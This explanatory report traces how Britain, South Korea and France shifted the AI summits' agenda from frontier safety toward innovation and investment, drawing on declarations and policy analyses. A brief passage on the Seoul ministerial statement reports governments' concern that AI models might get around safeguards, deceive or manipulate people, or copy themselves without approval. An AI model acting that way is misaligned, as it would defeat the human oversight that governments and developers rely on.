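# How host countries changed the agenda of the international AI summits, 2023 to 2027

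## How the AI summits work and what a host controls

The international AI summits are meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. The British government held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a country estate north of London, and limited it to the safety of the most powerful AI systems. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and the stated subject has moved from safety to action and investment, then to development and access. Each summit has produced a declaration that governments endorse but that is not legally binding. Four summits have taken place and two more are planned.

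| Date | Host | Official name | Countries taking part | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | 28, counting the host, plus the European Union | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | AI Seoul Summit | The same group as at Bletchley | Seoul Declaration, with the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
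| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | More than 90 expected beforehand | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | More than 100 | New Delhi Declaration |
| June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | AI Summit (provisional) | Not yet known | None yet |
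| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | AI Summit (provisional) | Not yet known | None yet |

The country figures are not directly comparable. Those for Bletchley, Seoul and Paris come from *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written shortly before the Paris meeting, so the Paris figure is a forecast. The New Delhi figure counts delegations. None of the figures counts the governments that endorsed the final text, and that number can be much smaller.

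The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, produced the memo after a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits. It is the fullest account of how hosts have run the summits. It starts from the premise that the most capable AI systems should remain the main subject, so it is better evidence about how the summits are run than about whether changing the subject was a mistake.

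### How a country becomes host

The AI summits began with a meeting rather than a treaty, and they still have no charter, fixed membership or secretariat, meaning a permanent staff that keeps records, prepares meetings and follows up on promises between summits. Governments usually sign a treaty first. The treaty creates an organisation, whose staff then convene the meetings, as the secretariat of the UN climate convention does for the yearly climate conferences.

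There is also no rule for choosing the next host. In effect, a country volunteers and nobody objects. Velasco and colleagues called the process ad hoc. The British government announced at Bletchley that South Korea would co-host a smaller, partly online meeting within six months and that France would hold the next full summit. India co-chaired the Paris summit, where its prime minister, Narendra Modi, offered to host the next one. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed in February 2026 that Geneva would follow New Delhi. The participating governments did not vote on any of these choices, and nobody has published criteria for hosts.

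Governments volunteer to host the summits. Because hosting is expensive, they generally want something from it, whether diplomatic standing, investment or a say over future rules, and this affects the agenda. Velasco and colleagues credited part of the summits' early success to the first hosts' expertise in advanced AI safety, the original subject, and warned that later hosts might have less of it.

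### What the host decides

The host's most visible choice is the summit's name, which changed from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact". In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) interpret these changes as a move away from governance and safety toward innovation and the promotion of national AI champions.

The host also chooses the summit's themes and can set up working groups to prepare them. Britain kept to one broad subject. France ran parallel tracks, including one on the future of work and another on innovation and culture, and set up working groups in the months before the summit. India organised its programme under three headings (People, Planet and Progress) and divided the preparation among seven working groups.

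The host also decides who attends each session. At Bletchley, ministers from all the invited governments met on the first day and endorsed the declaration. Only some leaders met on the second day, when they agreed a separate statement on safety testing. The Seoul summit followed the same pattern. The New Delhi summit was the first that was not invitation-only, but according to Alanoca and Okolo, Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, complained that civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended.

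The host's choice of date affects who attends. Nelson pointed out that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. The gaps between summits have also grown, from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and, if the plan holds, sixteen before Geneva. This means more time passes before ministers next meet and might ask about promises made at the previous summit.

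The declaration comes last. The host's officials write the first draft, and the other governments respond to it. The first draft matters because a subject in it stays unless somebody objects, while a delegation that wants to restore a missing subject has to propose new wording and find allies, usually with little time left.

These powers have limits. No government is obliged to attend, and a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. Velasco and colleagues thought that letting hosts shape the event around national priorities drew in presidents and prime ministers, whose personal involvement gave negotiators the leverage to get commitments from companies and other governments. Rigid rules might have made the series more orderly, but fewer leaders might have cared about it. The drawback, according to the same memo, is that topics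 can shift sharply from year to year and that work in progress can be neglected when the new host does not make it a priority.

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk, drift and dilution

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from one summit to the next. A system at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it by 2026. Velasco and colleagues preferred "advanced AI", which also includes specialised systems of comparable power.

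*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI. The usual examples are an attack with a biological weapon built with an AI system's help, a cyberattack on essential services, and a loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that is acting against their wishes. Biased decisions, lost jobs and the energy use of data centres may also be serious problems, but they are separate subjects, and much of the argument over the summits is about how much time each subject should get.

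*Agenda drift* is a change in the main subject of the summits from one to the next without a joint decision to change it. If the participating governments had agreed to turn from safety to development, that would be a change of policy. Drift happens when each host makes its own reasonable choice and those choices together shift the subject.

*Dilution* is the harmful kind of drift, in which earlier work loses attention, commitments or follow-up. For example, a host might add sessions on AI in farming. If ministers still receive the scientific review of risks that an earlier summit commissioned, and still ask companies about their earlier promises, the agenda has grown without dilution. If the farming sessions take up the time for this work, the agenda has been diluted. It can be impossible to tell the two cases apart from the programme alone.

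### How a rotating chair shapes an agenda

Political scientists have studied rotating chairs for decades, mostly in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws and a different country takes the chair every six months. Jonas Tallberg (2003) argued against the older view that this presidency carried responsibility without power. His paper, *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, distinguished three ways in which a chair influences what the others discuss.

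He called the first of these agenda-setting. *Many Policies, Little Time* (Vaznonytė, 2018) explains that, in his narrow sense of the term, a chair introduces new issues. France did this when it brought the future of work and culture into a series that had been about the safety of advanced systems.

Agenda-structuring means deciding which of the issues already on the agenda come first and how much time each receives. India did this when it made "safe and trusted AI" the subject of one of seven working groups, whereas safety had been the entire purpose of the Bletchley meeting.

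Agenda exclusion means keeping an issue off the agenda. Britain did this at the first summit, which it limited mostly to the dangers of the most powerful AI systems, leaving AI's wider economic opportunities largely to other forums. The agenda that later hosts departed from was therefore itself one host's choice, which the other governments had accepted by attending, without negotiating it.

Exclusion is the hardest of the three to observe, because an issue kept off the agenda leaves little trace. Vaznonytė called it the often neglected negative face of power and looked for it in EU lawmaking by checking individual laws step by step for signs of deliberate delay. In the summit series, the best available clue is a promise from an earlier meeting that the next host does not take up.

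A host can shape a summit's agenda without acting in bad faith. Tallberg (2002) argued in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* that a large negotiation will stall unless somebody manages the agenda, and that managing it always favours some issues at the expense of others. A chair also learns more than anyone else about what each party would accept, and it controls how often the parties meet, who speaks and whether they work from one text or several. It can use this knowledge and control to help the group reach agreement, and also to steer that agreement toward its own interests.

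The evidence on how far chairs shape agendas is mixed. Frank Häge's *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (2017) uses the length of every meeting held between 1995 and 2014 by the Council's working parties, the groups of officials who go through draft laws in detail. Häge calculated each policy area's monthly share of total meeting time, then estimated how much of the variation in that share lined up with changes of presidency. In almost every area, a considerable part did. He had no reliable measure of what each presidency wanted, so he treated the exercise as a test that could refute the theory but not decisively confirm it. He also cited Alexandrova and Timmermans (2013), which found that holding the presidency made no overall difference to the agenda of the European Council, where heads of government meet. That result deserves some weight because an AI summit is more like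 a meeting of leaders than a working party.

The rules and institutions around the EU chair also complicate the comparison. The review article *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* describes equal turns guaranteed by treaty, an 18-month programme drawn up with two other presidencies, and support from a permanent secretariat. Häge adds that any member state can demand that an item be put on the Council's agenda, and that the chair is by custom expected to be impartial in running negotiations, though not in choosing its priorities. Even so, Javier Solana, then the Council's most senior official, complained in 2001 that each presidency was tempted to "stamp their particular priorities on the Union".

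An AI summit host faces almost none of these restraints. According to Häge, other EU governments tolerate a chair's preferences partly because forcing an item onto the agenda takes a lot of effort and the chair will change within six months anyway. A subject that an AI summit host leaves out waits a year or more, and the next host may not want it. Tallberg (2002) expected rotation to give each chair some latitude because every member gets a turn, and expected chairs to respect a group's norms more when they will be dealing with the same partners for a long time. Most countries at the AI summits have no scheduled turn as host, and hosts are not scheduled to chair again.

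A summit host probably has more control over the agenda than an EU presidency does, but less over what follows from it. It cannot pass a law or bind its successor. If it wants a hundred delegations to endorse its declaration, it has a reason to write a text that nearly all of them can accept. Tallberg made a similar point about negotiations that require unanimity, which tend to settle on the lowest common denominator. A host that invites more delegations may therefore get a vaguer declaration without meaning to weaken it.

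### Measuring the change

Hosts can be compared by how prominent catastrophic risk was in the agreed text, who attended, and whether earlier projects continued and whether anyone reported on them.

**The agreed text.** A mention of catastrophic risk in a declaration means little by itself. The important questions are whether it is the main concern or one item on a long list, and whether governments attached any action to it, such as commissioning a report or setting a date to return to the question. Declarations are cautious documents, and officials may continue work that the text no longer mentions, so an omission is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that governments have dropped the subject.

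Total attendance is nearly useless for comparing who took part in the summits. Alanoca and Okolo gave about 100 participants for Bletchley, over 1,000 for Paris and 600,000 for New Delhi, but the New Delhi event was open to the public and included a large exhibition. It is more useful to know which governments sent leaders, whether the companies that build frontier AI joined the negotiations or only the publicity, whether China and the United States both attended, and which sessions were open to safety researchers and civil society groups. Inviting more people can make the series more legitimate, but it can also leave those able to act on frontier AI with less time together.

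**Continuity of earlier projects.** Bletchley and Seoul left several pieces of unfinished work: a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI, a set of state-backed institutes that test models, and promises from companies about severe risks. Some of this work was due under a later host. The companies that signed up in Seoul, for instance, were to present their risk management frameworks in Paris, at a summit whose organisers had chosen a different theme. The summits had no secretariat to keep a list, so the French government, the companies and outside researchers had to check who had delivered. This measure bears most directly on dilution, because it tracks whether projects keep producing results under an indifferent host, regardless of what the declaration says about them.

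## Britain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024: frontier safety, then safety with innovation

In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI, to be held by the end of 2019. No such meeting took place by then, and in June 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a summit, the subject had changed. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), describes the events in between. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month they also met Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI.

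The idea suited a government that did not want to regulate AI developers yet. In its white paper of March 2023, the government had put growth first and said it was too early for specific rules on the models behind ChatGPT. In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak said both that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework" and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, attacked that combination and called for binding requirements on the companies.

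### Misuse and loss of control

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) limited the summit's discussion to frontier AI, plus a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities, and to two kinds of risk: misuse (for example, in a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control. The government's background paper for the summit, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), was narrower still, leaving out powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for biology research.

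Officials left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the mass automation of jobs to other forums, without denying that these issues mattered. They argued that the summit should not repeat work already under way in national governments, the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI (a body that promotes responsible AI). They also wanted a discussion small enough to make progress, so they planned for about 100 participants.

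This argument was reasonable but incomplete. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, and the G7 had a code of conduct for developers. But 15 of the 28 countries at Bletchley belonged to neither the G7 nor the Council of Europe. A country like Kenya or Nigeria that worried more about biased software than about rogue AI had no say in either body.

### The objections, and what the government did about them

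On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations sent Sunak an open letter calling it a missed opportunity. The campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter with Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) set out their main complaint, that the organisers had chosen remote dangers over present ones. Their examples of present dangers were algorithms firing workers, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime.

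They also objected to the guest list. The companies that built frontier systems attended and were helping to shape the rules, while unions and community groups were mostly left out. This objection would stand even if Britain had chosen the right subject.

In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He had a point about the definition then in use, because four leading companies had defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the abilities of the best existing models, and no product on sale can meet that test. The British definition included models that "match or exceed" them, so it covered the best systems of the time, but it left out everything less capable,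 including most of the software that the letter complained about.

The government had most of its answers ready before the letter arrived. It had arranged four official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK to hear from people who would not be at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), published two weeks before the letter, included four roundtables on risk, one of which covered election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. After the summit, the government acknowledged in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that participants had disagreed about which risks came first, and added that they wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy as frontier risks. Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for responsible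 AI projects in Africa.

The critics got some change in the summit's subject but little in its guest list. The summary gave the number of representatives as about 150, including civil society leaders, but the format stayed small. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported verdicts on the first day that ranged from wasted opportunity to historic milestone.

### What the Bletchley Declaration contained

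Governments endorsed the declaration on the first day of the summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with AI's benefits for health, education, food security and the UN's development goals. It then turns to the risks of AI in daily life and lists fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the issues that need attention. The word "frontier" appears only after these passages.

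The declaration makes its central claim in the fourth paragraph, where governments agreed that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, from intentional misuse or from problems of control, and that these are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned disinformation as a risk that frontier systems might amplify. They also recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" only once and never uses the phrase "loss of control", though the summit's organisers had made loss of control one of their two themes.

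The governments said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous abilities. The declaration does not require reporting or set penalties.

The governments' own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and keep it up to date as the technology improved. Each would also develop domestic policies that reflected those risks, and they accepted that national approaches could differ. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

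The Bletchley declaration is broader than the summit's reputation suggests. One passage covers the digital divide and helping developing countries build their own capacity, and another covers "pro-innovation" regulation. Later hosts who wanted to talk about development or investment could point to language that everyone had accepted at Bletchley. The declaration was still a safety text, because it gave safety the most space and its agenda for joint work covered only frontier risk.

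### A large meeting and a small one

The organisers' most awkward decision was whether to invite China. Hawks in the Conservative Party opposed an invitation. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team thought that an agreement without Chinese support would mean much less, though nobody was sure that China would accept. China accepted, and DW reported that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told the opening session that his country was ready to work more closely with others on AI safety. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration.

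On the first day of the 2023 summit, ministers, companies and researchers met in eight roundtables. Four covered risks: misuse, unexpected leaps in ability, loss of control, and effects on society. The other four covered what developers, national governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record a particular worry about open-access models. Anyone can download these models, so a developer cannot take one back if it turns out to have dangerous abilities.

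On the smaller second day, Sunak held two sessions with what Britain called like-minded countries. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), one was to cover international priorities for the next five years and the other was to bring in the leading companies. The result was a plan for frontier testing in which governments would develop their own capacity to evaluate models and companies would support independent testing of their next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union, along with ten companies or company divisions, but not China.

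Reports conflict on whether China took part in the second day. VOA wrote that it did not. The Japan Times (2023) reported a Chinese science ministry statement that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, although he was missing from the handshakes and the group photograph. Both may be right, because the programme had Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, meeting her counterparts again while Sunak met the smaller group, and the Chinese account fits Donelan's meeting.

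This arrangement made the summit workable and set a pattern. The large group, which included China, agreed on a description of the problem, while the small group agreed on what to do about it. As a result, neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company backed the only promise to test models.

### How the agenda widened in Seoul

South Korea and Britain ran the next summit together in May 2024. Before it began, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak announced its themes in a joint article that promoted "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. Yoon said in his opening speech that the summit would expand the discussion to innovation and inclusivity.

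South Korea had its own reasons for this. Yoon wanted the country to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China, and its chip industry stood to gain from a discussion of energy use. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* credited the country with getting its ideas on energy-efficient AI and semiconductors into the ministers' text. In that text, the ministers encouraged companies to use "low-power AI chips". South Korea's foreign ministry also ran an AI Global Forum alongside the summit, where fourteen companies agreed to a business pledge on responsible development and sharing AI's benefits.

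Like Bletchley, the summit had separate sessions for leaders and ministers, but this time the leaders met first. They met by video on 21 May and issued the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers met in person on 22 May and issued a longer Ministerial Statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts.

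| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Frontier risk, after passages on benefits and everyday harms | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" | The same three goals, with a section on each |
| Strongest description of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | A "broad range of risks" | "Severe risks" |
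| Dangers specified | Misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | None | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight |
| Work for governments | Shared science on frontier risk and national policies to match | Support for safety institutes and cooperation between them | Risk thresholds, outside evaluations and testing guidelines |
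| Role of developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety | "Particular responsibility", with a note of the new company commitments | "Particular responsibility", with safeguards such as human oversight |
| Development and access | The digital divide and capacity in developing countries | The digital divide and the UN development goals | Education, joint research, and easier access to AI resources for small firms and universities |
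| Name for the meetings | "AI Safety Summits" | "AI Summit dialogues" | Each summit by its own name |
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU, including China | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU, without China |

The leaders' declaration is the weaker of the two texts on catastrophic risk. Its nine paragraphs mention neither weapons nor loss of control, and the leaders dropped the word "safety" when referring to the summit series as a whole. Someone who read only this declaration would conclude that the summits had already changed subject.

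The ministers were much more exact about control than governments had been at Bletchley. They recognised that a model might get around its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human approval. They wanted more evidence about systems with advanced "agentic" abilities, which let them carry out tasks on their own. They also accepted that governments should set up frameworks to manage the risks, promote credible outside testing, and help to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. However, their account of severe risks left out cybersecurity, one of the two fields that had worried governments most at Bletchley, and they replaced "catastrophic" with "severe".

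Safety is the first and longest of the ministers' three sections. The innovation section covers public services, manufacturing, finance and the energy use of data centres. The inclusivity section is mostly about education, digital skills and the role developing countries should play.

One ministerial session also took up subjects that Britain had left to other forums the year before. According to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, ministers discussed energy, labour-market effects and misinformation under the heading of sustainability and resilience.

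### Who signed in Seoul

Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, the same governments that joined Sunak's testing agreement at Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues contrast China's signature at Bletchley with its absence from the Seoul Declaration, but that comparison is a bit misleading because China was never part of the leaders' group. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

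China's absence from the Ministerial Statement matters more, because that text was the real successor to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government reported in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and that China joined the day's discussions on safety. Yet China is missing from the British, Australian and Japanese lists of countries that adopted the statement, and The Independent reported that it did not sign. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but the official lists contradict this. The official records give no reason for China's decision.

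Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Seoul ministers' list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. New Zealand later added its name to the Bletchley Declaration, in October 2024.

### Drift or follow-through?

Soon after the Seoul summit, CSIS analysts found "some merit" in the criticism that it had diluted the focus on AI safety, which had set the first summit apart from many other meetings on AI. Attendance and press coverage were both down, though the analysts expected that of a "mini summit". French officials had also told them that safety would be one of five topics in Paris.

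If the drift did start in Seoul, Britain took part in it. Sunak endorsed the three themes before the summit and the declaration afterwards. Participants at Bletchley had also asked for some of this. The chair's summary has a long passage on inclusivity, on developing countries that lack the technology to build their own systems, and on making AI's benefits widely available. Seoul was arguably not drift at all, because governments openly adopted the three goals in a joint text, whereas Britain had fixed Bletchley's narrower subject before the summit. But the two hosts had already announced Seoul's themes, and governments that only signed a declaration at the end had little part in choosing them.

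Donelan saw the summit differently. She called it the start of "Phase Two", in which concrete steps would follow from the general concerns of Bletchley. The results gave her some support. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the leaders' group agreed that their safety institutes would cooperate as a network, which CSIS counted as a substantive result. Press coverage at the time also presented safety as still a focus of the summit. eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* put safety "front and centre" of the agenda.

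The British press release oversold one result by saying that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. In the statement itself, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris, and no government had to accept those proposals. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada similarly criticized the summit as a whole for producing voluntary promises without specific criteria for judging whether a system was safe.

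Velasco and colleagues cite Seoul as a precedent for a summit that keeps advanced AI as its subject while adding its opportunities. That fits most of the Ministerial Statement, though not the session on jobs and misinformation. For 2024 alone, Donelan's view holds up better than the charge of dilution. Safety was no longer the only subject, but the work begun at Bletchley continued, and some of it now had a deadline. But every deadline fell at or before the next summit, which neither Britain nor South Korea would lead.

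### What later hosts inherited

The Bletchley chair's summary lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants agreed to discuss again at the summits in South Korea and France. The Seoul summit took up only some of them. The last, on sharing AI's benefits fairly, grew into one of the summit's three goals. The first suggested that voluntary promises would eventually need the force of law, and on this the ministers only recognised their role in establishing "frameworks". Open-source models and election interference, also on the list, do not appear by name in the Seoul texts.

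Taken together, the two summits handed on these tasks, of which only the first three had a date:

1. Publish the final version of the scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, now the International AI Safety Report, before the Paris summit, and support further editions.
2. Develop proposals on risk thresholds, and on the model abilities that could pose severe risks, in time for governments to consider them before Paris.
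3. See that the companies publish their safety frameworks before Paris, as they promised in Seoul.
4. Turn the safety institutes' intention to cooperate into a working network that shares methods, evaluation data and testing guidelines.
5. Carry out the testing that governments and companies agreed on at Bletchley, including tests before a model's release.
6. Gather evidence on AI agents and on systems that might evade human oversight.
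7. Decide whether any safety promises should become law, and whether developers of the most capable models should have to prove them safe before release.
8. Settle how early in a model's training governments should test it, how often a system may fail, and whether AI in critical infrastructure needs an infallible off-switch.
9. Return to the questions of open-source models and election interference.
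10. Bring more countries into the work on frontier risk, as governments resolved at Bletchley, and keep China in the discussions.
11. Follow up the newer promises on education, access to AI resources, energy use and joint research with developing countries.

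## France in 2025: action, investment and public-interest AI

Several tasks left over from the Bletchley and Seoul summits were due by February 2025, when France held the next summit in Paris. France kept safety on the programme but focused the event on other subjects, and called it the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adopting AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity rather than risk management.

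The event was also much bigger. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a programme that ran from 6 to 11 February. It began with a scientific conference and a weekend on AI and culture that was open to the public. On 10 February, governments, companies, researchers, artists and journalists met for a forum in the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. Heads of state and government held their own session there the next day, while companies and investors attended a business day elsewhere in the city.

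### Five tracks, with safety inside one

Macron's special envoy for the summit was Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired France's national commission on AI. Five other envoys each ran a track with its own theme and preparatory group. The groups began meeting in summer 2024, months before the American election. India, as co-chair, took part in all five groups.

*France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a summary by the law firm Akin, gives the aim of each track. Most of the participation figures come from the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Those for the governance track come from *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by Singh and Verdier, who chaired the track for India and France.

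| Track | French envoy | Stated aim | Who helped to prepare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Interest AI | Martin Tisné | Build open public infrastructure that serves social, economic and environmental goals | More than 200 people |
| Future of Work | Sana de Courcelles | Promote uses of AI that improve productivity and well-being | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions and researchers |
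| Innovation and Culture | Roxanne Varza | Support sustainable innovation, especially in the cultural industries | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries, on sustainability |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Build trust on a scientific consensus about safety and security | More than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies |
| Global Governance of AI | Henri Verdier | Shape an effective and inclusive framework for international governance | 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations |

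The organisers placed the safety of advanced systems under Trust in AI. In the press kit, they described safety and security as central to trust, and trust as a prerequisite for their "overarching aim: public interest artificial intelligence". Safety, which had been the purpose of the British summit, was now a condition for public-interest AI.

The organisers reasoned that Bletchley had begun building a scientific consensus on risk, so the next step was to develop open technical tools and common standards. They promised results on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use and manipulated information, and said that the summit would "take stock" of the companies' voluntary commitments. However, their description of the track left out loss of control, one of Britain's two themes, and did not name biological weapons. None of the summit's three official objectives was specifically about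 safety. They were wider access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", more environmentally friendly AI, and effective and inclusive global governance.

A few weeks before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a post by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues from the research group GovAI, still described safety as a core component of the event. The post called for governments to report progress on the companies' safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes, and to renew their support for all three.

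### What France and Europe wanted

Macron wrote in the press kit that the future of AI was a political issue, "one of sovereignty and strategic independence". The organisers then described France's strengths for four pages before explaining the summit. They reported about €2.5 billion in spending under the national AI strategy since 2018, and more than 1,000 AI start-ups that had raised money in France. Two pages later they counted 590 start-ups in 2023, so these figures need some caution.

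France is home to Mistral AI, which builds large models, and Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing open ones. A summit that promoted open models and warned against a few companies controlling the market was therefore also good for French firms. The concern could still be sincere, and the organisers reported strong demand from developing countries for AI services that would not leave them dependent on others.

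Low-carbon electricity linked France's environmental aim to its commercial one. The organisers cited forecasts that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and called this unsustainable. They also noted that 93% of French electricity was low-carbon in 2023, that France had exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, and that a planned law would speed up permits and grid connections for data centres. If governments agreed that AI should run on low-carbon power, France would have plenty to sell. Macron put it more bluntly, contrasting Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug" (The Journal, 2025).

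France offered itself as a coordinator of international AI rules. According to the press kit, only seven countries, including France, took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. The organisers argued that the answer was to coordinate the existing initiatives rather than create a single new one, a job for which a country that belonged to all of them was well placed.

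The organisers also praised Europe for combining innovation with regulation, whereas Macron used his speech closing the first day to ask the EU to simplify its rules. He said that Europe was back in the race but "too slow" for investors.

### The investment announcements

The largest figures from Paris were for investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with €200 billion for AI in Europe. Both figures appear in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Von der Leyen's total included €20 billion for four very large computing centres. A coalition of more than 60 European companies also planned to invest €150 billion over five years. These totals may overlap, so adding them together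 would probably overstate the investment.

The summit mainly gave leaders and investors an occasion to announce these plans, which governments did not negotiate there. Two foreign investors accounted for roughly half of the French figure or more. The United Arab Emirates offered €30–50 billion for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian firm Brookfield offered €20 billion. Relying this much on foreign money fit poorly with the goal of sovereignty, although the data centres would be in France.

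### Bouverot's proposals and what came of them

In the introduction to the press kit, Bouverot proposed exhibiting 50 projects that used AI for the UN's development goals and launching a large initiative to make access to AI more equal. She also wanted governments to plan the digital and environmental transitions together, and to discuss how generative AI was affecting public debate and access to reliable information. She hoped that a week of practical demonstrations would move people "from science fiction to reality".

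The projects were the easiest part, because the Paris Peace Forum had already selected about 50 of them before the summit opened.

The access initiative became Current AI, a foundation that funds "public goods" in AI such as open datasets and open-source tools. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced an initial $400 million from all its backers combined, including the French government, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropies, although some accounts credit the sum to France alone. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, gave the target as $2.5 billion in total over five years. The nine founding governments were France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, India, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

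Current AI was the closest the Paris summit came to creating a new joint institution, and it had money from the start, unlike anything in the Bletchley or Seoul declarations. But its $400 million was less than half of one per cent of the private investment that Macron announced for France. Computer Weekly reported that its work would include healthcare, linguistic diversity, and the safety and auditing of AI systems. It also quoted Macron saying that the foundation would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", so he evidently saw it as industrial policy too.

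Bouverot's environmental proposal led to the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France set up with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counts 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, five international organisations and ten countries (11 according to Computer Weekly). The ministry said they would work through "dialogue and ambitious collaborative initiatives". This wording is softer than that of the press kit, which had called for commitments to use low-carbon energy and for new standards. Climate Action reported a more specific result, with Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, saying the agency would open an observatory in April to gather data on AI's electricity use.

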